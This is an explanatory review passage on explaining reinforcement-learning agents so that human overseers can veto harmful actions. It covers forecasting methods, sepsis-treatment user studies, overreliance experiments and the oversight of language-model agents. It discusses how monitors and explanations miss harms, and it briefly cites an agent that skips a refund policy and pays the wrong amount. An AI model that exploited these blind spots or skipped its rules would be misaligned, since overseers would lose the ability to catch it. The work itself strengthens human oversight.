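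In a pilot survey, 82 people compared example explanations and tended to prefer those that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey measured only preferences. Van der Waa and colleagues also note that the best single action was mostly obvious in their simple grid.

Following the most likely path is a serious weakness for oversight. If a taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move, the most likely trajectory contains no traffic jams, even though the chance of at least one delay in ten moves is 65%. Similarly, a 20% chance of an overshoot may not appear in the warfarin patient's most likely future.

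### A forecast for every step

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, avoid this by averaging over all possible futures. A person first chooses an outcome function $o$, which assigns a number to each transition. It could be the reward, or it could be 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise. If $X_h$ is the number for the transition $h$ steps from now, the *expected future outcome* of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the average of $X_h$ over all the runs that could follow:

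$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[X_h \mid S_0=s,\ A_0=a\right]$$

For an event, this is the probability that it happens at step $h$. If $o$ is the reward, the discounted sum of these numbers is the action value:

$$q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h^\pi(s,a)$$

In the invented dosing week, the moderate increase had a return of 2.51 and the large one 1.54. The decomposition shows that the large increase reaches the range a day sooner but leaves it on day 5, which nobody could tell from the two returns alone.

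One could estimate each $O_h$ by averaging recorded runs, but those runs would have to follow the policy after the first action, and a policy rarely tries the actions it considers bad. An overseer needs a forecast for exactly such actions, because the fallback may be one of them. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore use *fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning*, which can learn from data that another policy produced:

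1. Keep a separate estimate $Q_h(s,a)$ of the discounted sum of outcomes over the next $h$ steps, for every $h$ from 1 to a chosen horizon $H$. Set $Q_0$ to 0.
2. Take a recorded step in which action $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$ with outcome $o$, and look up the action $a'$ that the policy would choose in $s'$.
3. Move $Q_h(s,a)$ a little towards $o + \gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')$.
4. When the estimates have settled, subtract neighbouring ones to get the outcome at a single step: $O_h = (Q_{h+1} - Q_h)/\gamma^h$.

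The one-step estimate depends only on the outcome just observed, and each longer estimate, up to $H$ steps, depends on the estimate one step shorter. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that these estimates converge for problems small enough to list every state-action pair in a table, as long as the data keep revisiting every pair.

Unlike behaviour scores, these forecasts differ between plants A and B. If the event is "the batch spoils", the forecast for plant A is 0 at every step, while for plant B it is 0 up to step 19 and 1 at step 20.

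### A taxi that may run out of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that must fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, which wastes the fuel. The taxi loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel and gains 20 for a completed trip. They trained six forecasts over 30 steps, one each for dropping off, picking up, refuelling, running out of fuel, traffic and moving.

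With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it showed refuelling first and a drop-off no earlier than step 23. A person could see when the policy starts to refuel, and that with 10 units the agent accepts a small chance of running out of fuel at step 10.

In another state, the agent chose to go south. The forecast showed a quick pickup and drop-off, but also about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The forecast for going east showed a comparable risk and a longer trip, so the fuel risk was not by itself a clear reason to veto going south.

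If both actions carry a 50% risk, a plot of only the difference between them would show zero, and the overseer would not learn that both are dangerous and that it might be time to look for a third. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives another reason to show both forecasts in full. In its user study, complete explanations of a policy generally worked better than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer.

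Because the taxi's world is small, Ruggeri and colleagues could compute the true probabilities and compare them with the forecasts. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) and the largest error, both in percentage points.

| Event | Typical error, chosen action | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, chosen action | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |
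| Pickup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18 | 21 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 1.3 | 23 | 21 |
| Out of fuel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 17 | 34 |
| Traffic | 1.6 | 1.6 | 28 | 48 |
| Move | 2.2 | 2.4 | 28 | 78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, which is true on average. The typical error for running out of fuel is tiny, though, probably in large part because the true chance is close to zero in many states and steps. An overseer may have to decide in a state where it is higher. If the threshold for a veto is 10%, an error of 17 points can easily reverse the decision, and the forecast for the alternative can be off by twice as much.

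An undertrained forecast also makes harm look less likely than it is, because all the estimates start at zero. The only notable errors Ruggeri and colleagues saw were underestimates. Each forecast needed five million training steps, ten times as many as the taxi's policy. That much training is possible in a simulator but not in a clinic.

### What lies beyond the horizon

A forecast has to stop somewhere. If every outcome lies between −1 and 1, the part of the value that a forecast of $H$ steps leaves out is at most

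$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the discounted sum of an outcome of 1 at every later step. With 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 0.05, out of a largest possible value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is about 60 out of 100, so more than half of the value could lie beyond the horizon. Getting the limit down to 0.05 would take about 750 steps.

Something important can still happen later even when the limit is small, because the limit measures importance with the agent's own discounting. At a discount factor of 0.9, a disaster worth −1 that is certain to happen at step 60 changes the value by less than 0.002, well within the 0.05 that the forecast leaves out. In the valve example, a forecast covering steps 0 to 19 would be the same for both plants, just as the behaviour scores were.

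Designers should therefore choose the horizon based on how long the harm can take to appear. For warfarin, it has to be longer than the week or so that a dose change takes to reach full effect. Event probabilities don't need discounting, and Ruggeri and colleagues trained the taxi's forecasts without it.

### Forecasts inside the agent's own network

Ruggeri and colleagues add their forecasts to an already trained policy from outside. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents temporal reward decomposition, which instead changes the agent's own value network. For each action, the network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all later reward. The agent adds up these numbers for each action to choose what to do.

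In an example from Towers and colleagues, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes have similar values, 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The separate outputs give the discounted reward at each time step, which is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for going up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for going down.

The last number ensures that no part of the value is missing, but gains and losses within it can cancel out. A later gain of 50 and a later loss of 50 would appear as 0. The designers can reach further ahead without a larger network by grouping several steps into each output, but this makes the timing less exact.

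Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to produce these outputs. In one set of runs with 25 steps, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals: 399 versus 387 in Breakout, 1,444 versus 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 versus 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. Training was about 10% slower. In one Space Invaders position, the forecast peaked sharply at steps 6 and 15 for the next two hits, but the third and fourth were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain.

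In the submarine game Seaquest, the forecasts for firing and for doing nothing differed by one early peak and one slightly later peak, then became the same. Firing now only brought the reward forward. A pattern like this would mean that an overseer could briefly delay the action to check something and lose very little.

The agent chooses its actions with these same numbers, so the explanation can't describe a different policy from the one in use. But it also contains every mistake in the agent's values. If the network overestimates the value of an unfamiliar state, as the Amidar agents did, the same error will make the agent choose an action that leads there and make the forecast for that action look good.

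### Videos and imagined situations

Forecasts of rewards or named events reduce the future to a few numbers. An explanation can instead show what happened in a similar situation during training. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches the agent's training for an observation similar to the current one and plays a video of what the agent did next. In the study, these videos helped people more than a written summary of the reward forecast did.

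A video can show a problem that nobody thought to put on a list. But it is only one example, and its situation may differ in an important detail from the one the overseer is judging. If an action causes harm 5% of the time, a single video will show no harm 95% of the time, and even 20 independent videos have a 36% chance of showing none.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* creates its alternative situations by running a learned model in both directions. The forward part predicts what would follow from the action the user preferred, and the reverse part works back from that result to a picture of the situation in which the agent would have chosen that action. The researchers tested these pictures with 70 people. All of them saw a video and four snapshots of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple game after someone had tampered with its surroundings, and 37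 also saw the generated picture for each snapshot. Participants then had to identify which object had been changed, and how, from 16 possible combinations.

| What someone had done | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
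| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large improvement, and participants also reported a lower workload, with no significant difference in time. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the agents to one fixed layout so that they would fail, which probably made the generated pictures unusually informative. An agent trained with the milk always in one place gives a clear picture of where the milk should be.

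Participants also had to diagnose a failure that had already happened, not predict whether the agent would fail, and the pictures showed the situation before the action, not its consequences. The trial is good evidence for using this kind of explanation in repair work, but only indirect evidence for using it in vetoes. People who saw the pictures reported more trust in the agent, even though it had failed in all four scenarios.

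### Risk estimates on a map of the policy

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues separate safety from the rest of the return by training two value functions for a finished policy, one for the task reward and one for expected discounted safety violations. They group similar states into clusters and draw the policy as a graph, which shows both values at each cluster and uses arrows for the actions that lead from one cluster to another. The second value function can also trigger an automatic veto, in which a separate safety policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of the agent's action exceeds a threshold.

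The risk figures in the graph are rough. Each is an average over a cluster, so a cluster with 99 safe states and one state with a risk of 0.8 would have a risk figure of 0.008. In a navigation task with five versions of an agent, the normalised error of the risk figures ranged from 33% to 63%. Only one version had an error below 33.5%, although the paper's introduction gives that as the upper limit.

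In user studies with 270 people, participants answered questions about agents that an attacker was pushing into danger, some with a safety mechanism and some without. They also chose the safer of two agents. Averaged over the three safety mechanisms, the results were:

| | Values for single states | Graph without values | Graph with values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, agents without protection | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
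| Correct answers, agents with protection | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Chose the safer agent | 70.0% | 84.4% | 81.1% |

The graph seems to have helped, but there is little sign that adding the risk estimates to it did. The estimates made no difference for the unprotected agents, where an overseer would need them most. Participants had also watched videos of the agents succeeding or failing, so they didn't have to rely on the explanations alone.

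### Choosing an explanation in plain language

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to choose among these methods. One model reads the user's question and picks a tool: SHAP for questions about inputs, a forecast for questions about expected results, or a simulation of an alternative. Other models write and check any code the tool needs, and another describes the resulting plots in words.

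On 90 test questions about a controller for four connected water tanks, the best of four OpenAI models picked the right tool 97.5% of the time after seeing a few examples. Users could ask for a "more conservative" controller or for a simple on-off rule, and the system would simulate it. In one case it simulated the opposite of the agent's actions. The level in one tank then temporarily moved less in the wrong direction, but the level in another moved more, and the written explanation correctly linked this to how the tanks share water.

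The 97.5% measures how often users get the kind of explanation they ask for. A pharmacist who asks which inputs led to the dose will get a SHAP plot, even if the decision depends on the risk of an overshoot. For a veto, showing the forecasts for both the action and the fallback by default would be safer. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations themselves only by inspecting examples. The forecasts also require a simulator.

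The system's handling of alternatives suits vetoes because it can hold a different action for a set period and then return control to the original policy. A pharmacist might similarly keep the current dose for a week before the agent makes a new proposal.

### When an average hides a catastrophe

An expected outcome can look harmless even when some possible outcomes are dangerous. Suppose one dose gives every patient an INR of 2.5, while another gives 95% of patients an INR of 2.3 and the remaining 5% a dangerous 6.3. The expected INR is 2.5 for both doses. Forecasting the probability of an INR above 5 distinguishes them, because it is 0% for the first dose and 5% for the second.

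Probabilities for single steps can still mislead, because they don't determine the probability of danger over the whole period. Suppose the forecast gives a 2% chance of a dangerous INR on each of the next ten days. This forecast fits a case where the same 2% of patients are in danger every day, and also one where a different 2% are in danger each day, for a total of 20%. If the overseer blocks doses that put more than 10% of patients in danger at any point, they should approve the dose in the first case and block it in the second.

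The designers can avoid this by forecasting only the event's first occurrence. A patient can have only one first dangerous reading, so the daily probabilities add up to the chance of having any dangerous reading within the horizon. This requires the state to record whether the event has already occurred. The taxi's forecasts for running out of fuel already count only a first occurrence, because the episode ends when the fuel runs out.

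Ruggeri and colleagues do not forecast the full range of outcomes or estimate how uncertain each forecast is, leaving both to future work. Both would matter for quantities that don't divide neatly into events.

### When nobody named the harm

A forecast of named events can show only the events on its list. The taxi's six events and the end of the episode account for every reward in that world, but a list that covers every reward can still omit harms. For example, the warfarin agent could not learn to avoid a side effect that leaves the INR unchanged, and neither a decomposition of its reward nor a forecast of INR values would show that side effect.

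Adding a category for "anything else" is of limited help. In the taxi experiment, Ruggeri and colleagues subtracted the other forecast probabilities from 1 to get the probability that the episode had ended. Those forecasts tended to be too low, so the result was too high, and the researchers had to label it "terminated/unknown".

Simulated trajectories and videos are the better safeguard here because a person may notice something odd that no classifier is designed to detect, but they show only what the simulator or recording contains. An overseer who knows of an unlisted harm should be able to add it and have a new forecast trained. If the data include that harm, this can be done without changing the policy.

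### When the forecast and the policy share their data

Suppose the records contain 100 patients who received a large dose increase, and none of them had a severe bleed. The agent learns to treat the increase as safe, and a forecast trained on the same records estimates the risk as close to zero. But if the true risk were 3%, 100 cases without a bleed would still occur about 5% of the time. If the penalty for a bleed is 1,000, a 3% risk is well above the veto threshold of about 1.1%.

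The forecast adds no independent evidence in this case, although it looks like a second opinion. The proof that fixed-horizon learning converges does not help either, because it assumes the data cover every action in every state, and doctors avoid doses they expect to be dangerous.

The coffee experiment paper describes a similar limit. Its reverse model trains on the same data as the agent, which ties it closely to what the agent has learned but makes it less reliable in situations the agent rarely encountered. According to the paper, world models also tend to lose information about parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy. An overseer's fallback may lead into those parts.

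A forecast from a different source, such as another hospital's records or a pharmacological model of how warfarin acts, would be a better check. It could be more useful for a veto even if it were less accurate on average, because it would be less likely to fail in the same cases as the agent.

### When the forecast assumes that vetoes stop

Temporal Policy Decomposition can forecast the consequences of any first action, including the fallback, but it assumes that the agent's policy chooses every later action. The forecast can therefore understate the benefit of a veto. Suppose it gives a 20% chance of a dangerous INR for the large increase and 15% for keeping the current dose. Most of the 15% may come from the assumption that the agent will make the same increase next week. If the pharmacist would block that increase too, the risk after a veto might be only 1%.

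The opposite mistake is possible too. If a doctor usually corrects the dose after a test on day 4, a forecast that leaves out this correction will exaggerate the danger of approving the increase.

The consequences of an action depend on both the agent and the people around it, so the forecast should account for both. Fixed-horizon learning can do this with a small change. The second step of the procedure looks up the action that would go ahead in $s'$ after any veto or correction, instead of the action the agent would choose. The forecast then depends on the overseer's rule for vetoing and correcting actions, so someone has to write that rule down or estimate it from past decisions.

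### Attribution applied to a forecast

Feature attribution becomes more useful to an overseer when it is applied to a forecast. Towers and colleagues used GradCAM, a saliency method based on gradients inside the network, to explain the expected reward at a single future step for an agent playing Breakout. The map was brightest around the ball for the reward one step ahead, but the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. A saliency map of the agent's total value would have mixed the two.

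In the pharmacist's case, Shapley values would explain the forecast's 20% chance that the INR rises above 4 after the large increase. If the average chance is 5%, they would divide the 15-point difference among the patient's features. Suppose a newly prescribed medicine accounts for 11 of those points. The pharmacist could then ask whether the patient is taking it. If the patient stopped last week, the forecast is out of date, and rerunning it without the medicine would give the corrected risk.

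One could also score each feature by how much it contributes to the difference between the forecasts for the proposed dose and the fallback. A feature that raises the risk equally under both, such as an illness that makes bleeding more likely at any dose, would score zero. The remaining scores would show which facts make the proposed dose riskier than the fallback, and those facts are worth checking before a veto.

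These scores have the same problems with impossible inputs and disagreement between methods, and they show what a forecast relies on, not whether it is correct. But a mistake is easier to catch here than in an explanation of the agent's choice, because the pharmacist knows a good deal about what makes a patient's INR rise and can check the scores against that knowledge.

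## How people judge agents when given explanations

A pharmacist could misread a correct explanation, or read it correctly and still make the wrong decision. Only experiments with people can show how often either happens, and few such experiments exist. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, and only 16 of those papers included a user study.

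In most studies of agent explanations, participants predict the agent's next action. Towers and colleagues (2025) instead asked participants what the agent was trying to achieve over the whole game.

### Guessing an agent's goal

They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze, avoids ghosts, and can hunt the ghosts for a short time after eating an energy pill. Each agent had a different reward:

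- 1 point for every dot;
- 1 point for every energy pill and every ghost it ate;
- 0.5 points for every step it survived;
- −0.5 points for every step it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

One hundred people recruited online each answered 16 questions. Every question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant had to choose that agent's goal from the four. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

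Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. One was a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training, and another was a chart and written summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps. The other two covered only the next action, one with a sentence describing it and the other with a SARFA saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influenced it.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident", and "unconfident" includes "very unconfident". Neutral answers count only towards the first column.

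| Explanation | Correct, all answers | Answers rated confident | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 38% |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 35% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 33% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 18% |

When shown the saliency map, people were confident in almost half of their answers, but those confident answers were no more accurate than guesses. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy only when people were shown the videos.

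People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. On a five-point scale, participants rated their understanding of the videos at 3.56 and of the next-action sentences at 3.50, although they got nearly twice as many answers right with the videos. They rated the reward forecast lowest, at 3.01, but it produced the second-best results. A developer who chose an explanation by asking overseers which one they understood could easily choose a useless one.

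The saliency maps misled people, and the most common answer about each of the four agents' goals was wrong. People most often thought that the dot-eating agent was after pills and ghosts, that the agent after pills and ghosts was trying to survive, and that the agent trying to survive was after pills and ghosts. For the agent rewarded for dying, the most common answer, given 37 times out of 100, was that it was trying to eat dots.

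Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks rely on different features for a given goal. A simpler problem may also be that an agent that avoids a ghost and an agent that runs into it must both locate the ghost, so a bright patch on the ghost fits either goal. But 91 correct answers out of 400 is within the range expected from guessing, so the study doesn't show that the maps are worse than no explanation.

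The reward forecast did well mainly because of one agent. In 50.5% of cases, people recognised the agent that was rewarded for dying, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. They recognised the other three about 30% of the time on average. A forecast of named events, such as "eats a ghost at step 12", might have been easier to use than a forecast of points, but the study did not include one.

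Videos were the best of the four explanations. With them, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with five to nine people for each of the other explanations and about five expected from guessing. But even with a video, people recognised the agent that was rewarded for dying in only 45 of 100 answers, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive.

The study had no group that saw the game screen without an explanation, and no attention checks after the start. Some participants said the instructions or explanations confused them. The task also did not test whether participants could veto an action, since someone who knows that an agent is collecting dots still has to judge whether its next move is dangerous.

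### Doctors and a learned sepsis policy

Several experiments have tested a learned policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with the professionals who might use it. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses. In 2018, researchers trained a policy called the AI Clinician on hospital records. Every four hours, it places a patient in one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of the two treatments. Its reward depends on whether the patient survives, which may not be known until many doses later.

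Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses for patients shown on a screen. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a list of the five most important features.

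Seeing the AI's dose changed the doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with prescriptions for the same patients based on the data alone. With the feature list, the change was 85 ml per hour. The vasopressor dose changed by the same amount with and without the list. The explanation had no measurable effect beyond that of the recommendation. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely than the others.

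The study could not show whether the explanations improved doctors' decisions, because it included no deliberately bad doses and had no agreed correct answers. An explanation could be valuable if it led doctors to accept good doses and reject bad ones, even if the average change stayed the same.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician and watched 24 clinicians think aloud while using it. They chose four patients for whom the policy's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done. Each clinician saw one patient without advice, one with a written recommendation, one with a SHAP chart added, and one with a chart comparing alternative treatments.

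The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the text alone, and reported a larger boost to their confidence. But their choices matched the AI's about 42% of the time in all three conditions with advice, compared with 33% without it. With only 24 decisions per condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so growing familiarity with the system may explain some of the higher ratings.

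In both studies, the feature scores explained why the policy had assigned the patient to a particular state, not why it recommended a particular dose for that state. The chart would have been the same if the policy had recommended the opposite treatment for that state. It did not show why a low blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement, would be a reason to start fluids rather than vasopressors. One clinician asked about this and rejected the advice.

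In the think-aloud sessions, half of the clinicians "negotiated" rather than simply accepting or rejecting a dose. For instance, they accepted the fluids but not the vasopressor, or postponed part of the treatment. One would have given fluids first and added a vasopressor if the patient did not respond within a couple of hours. Eleven wanted another bedside test, such as an ultrasound. For decisions like these, a doctor needs to know how soon a treatment should show an effect.

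Explanations of this kind are nevertheless common in research on sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of prediction models, found 64 studies that reported explanations, mostly from SHAP or similar methods. Few of the studies showed how the explanations would change what clinicians do.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a veto. In a mock hospital ward with a mannequin, real monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse, 38 doctors each assessed six patients. They prescribed doses, saw an AI recommendation, and could revise their prescription. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

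The researchers had made up the six recommendations. Four were safe and two were dangerously high or low, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe doses in the paper's abstract also includes cases in which doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

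In the earlier example, where 5% of proposals are harmful, these rates would give an average result of 5.58 per proposal, compared with 4.50 for approving everything. The vetoes would therefore be worthwhile even though only about 13% of them would block a harmful dose.

This advantage might disappear in practice, because the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. If doctors caught only half of the less obvious errors and still stopped 29% of safe doses, the average would fall to 3.94, and approving every dose would be better.

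All the recommendations came with four explanations: the most important features, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the difference in action value between the recommended dose and the alternatives, and the three most influential training cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these explanations were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case. As with plants A and B, nobody could have used the explanations alone to tell the two versions apart. To reach the 83%, the doctors must have relied on the dose itself and what they knew about the patient.

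This design was also not a fair test of consequence explanations. The mortality forecast stayed the same when the dose became dangerous, so it was wrong for at least one of the two doses, and the study doesn't show whether an accurate forecast would have helped.

The eye-tracking study covered 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI screen more often when the dose was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe doses. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe doses and 75 with safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that doctors looked at the explanations more when the dose was unsafe, but they acknowledge that the study was too small to rule this out.

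In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Unsafe advice also made doctors more likely to want a second opinion, from 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation to 57% after they saw an unsafe one.

### One recommendation, several options or a warning

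How a system presents its advice may matter more than feature scores. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 US critical-care physicians and six difficult cases. Their system used similar past patients to estimate the risk of death for each treatment, then showed the physician either the treatment with the lowest risk, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance.

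| Advice shown | Optimal treatment chosen | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did not perform significantly differently with any of the three formats than with no advice. But those who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendations were often poor. They seem to have treated the recommendation as a prompt to think again. One wrote that it felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan, did much better than those who chose something further away.

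A list of options to avoid is the closest of these formats to an automatic warning about a proposed action. With a poor-quality list, the share of physicians choosing a treatment on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, which suggests that a false warning can deter people from a good action. The lists gave no reasons, so we don't know whether physicians would have spotted the false warnings if they had seen the evidence behind them.

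### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations can reduce errors in some tasks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures *overreliance* as how often people agree with an AI when it is wrong. Its review of earlier experiments found little evidence that people and AI together do better than whichever is better alone. When people and AI were about equally accurate, explanations tended to make people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

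Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation, and that many will just accept the answer if checking takes as much work as solving the problem. They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

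The first experiment had 340 participants. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not in the easy (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but following a highlighted line until it crosses a wall is fairly quick. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so highlighting may have to save a lot of effort to reduce overreliance.

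The later experiments support the same account. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" are harder to use than a highlighted path because the reader has to trace them through the maze. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

The highlighted path is closer to a consequence explanation than to a SHAP plot, because it shows where a choice would lead. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare it to showing the next moves in a chess game. But every wrong answer in the maze came with a visible mistake, such as a path through a wall, and few real problems have this advantage. A pharmacist who sees a forecast of a 20% risk of an overshoot can't spot an error in it that way. The nearest equivalent would be to check the facts behind the forecast, such as whether the patient still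 takes the new medicine.

### Explanations that are persuasive

A written rationale can make people more likely to follow an AI's recommendation without improving their decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners working with MIT Solve, a programme that supports social innovation.

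Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the choice it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding rationales increased compliance further but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues found that people followed a rationale more when it was persuasive and consistent across the evaluation criteria. There were also signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject unconventional ideas with high potential more often.

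As with a blocked dose, nobody finds out what a rejected idea would have achieved. The result also suggests a risk for systems like *TalkToAgent*, which turn forecasts into fluent text. An overseer could be more likely to believe a wrong forecast if it is well written, and a paragraph is harder to check than a line through a maze.

### Limiting the choices without explaining them

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) describes a system that helps people without giving them explanations. In the study's game, a player fights a wildfire by choosing one burning tile after another, and each choice affects the fire at later steps. An AI agent estimates the value of each possible action, and the system lets the player choose only from those with the highest estimates.

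The system first rescales the action values in state $s$ so that the best action has $\tilde q(s,a) = 1$ and the worst has 0. It then permits the best action and every other action for which

$$\tilde q(s,a) + W \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, sets how much freedom the player has, and $W$ is a small random bonus. Suppose four actions have values of 50, 49, 40 and 30, which rescale to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. If we ignore the bonus, the player can choose between the first two actions when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and among all four when $\varepsilon = 1$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the player can only do what the AI would do.

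The random bonus makes the average result change smoothly as $\varepsilon$ changes, so a search can test a few widely spaced settings, discard the ranges that do badly and look more closely at the rest.

In a study of 1,600 people and 16,000 games, players with this support did about 30% better than players without it and over 2% better than the AI playing alone. The AI was much better than unaided players, so most of the improvement came from ruling out their worst moves. The more surprising 2% gain over the AI suggests that people can add something when the AI rates several actions almost equally good, without having to work out when to trust it.

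But in this game the AI restricts which actions the player can choose, which is the reverse of a veto. If the AI wrongly gives high values to several dangerous actions, the player may have no safe option. A warfarin system of this kind might offer the pharmacist only a moderate or large increase when the dose should stay the same.

### How close these tasks are to a veto

| Task | Did the choice affect later steps of the task? | Could the person block an agent's action? | What the researchers varied |
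|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man goals | No | No | Kind of explanation |
| Sepsis doses on a screen | No | No, but they could ignore advice | Advice with and without feature scores |
| Sepsis doses on a mock ward | No | Hypothetically | Safe and unsafe doses |
| Difficult sepsis cases | No | No, but they could ignore advice | Format of the advice |
| Mazes | No | No, but they could ignore advice | Explanation and difficulty |
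| Innovation screening | No | No, but they could ignore advice | Advice with and without a rationale |
| Wildfire game | Yes | No, the system limited the person | Number of permitted actions |

Only the wildfire game exposed players to delayed consequences, and it included neither explanations nor a veto. Sepsis treatment has delayed consequences, but in these studies each case ended with the prescription. The results can therefore show whether doctors recognise a dose that looks wrong when it is prescribed, but not whether they would recognise a reasonable-looking dose that causes harm after three more decisions, or correct it in time.

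Doing nothing also has a different effect when a person is receiving advice than when they are overseeing an agent. A doctor who ignores a recommendation gives the dose they had already planned, but an overseer who ignores a proposed action lets it go ahead. Experiments on advice may therefore underestimate how many harmful actions would get past a tired or busy overseer. Even on the mock ward, the researchers asked every doctor directly whether they would stop the dose, whereas a real infusion pump would give it unless someone intervened.

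## Overseeing language-model agents step by step

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a database or a web browser, and reading each result before it chooses the next call. One task can take dozens of calls, and some of them are irreversible. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, though every step in between may look fine.

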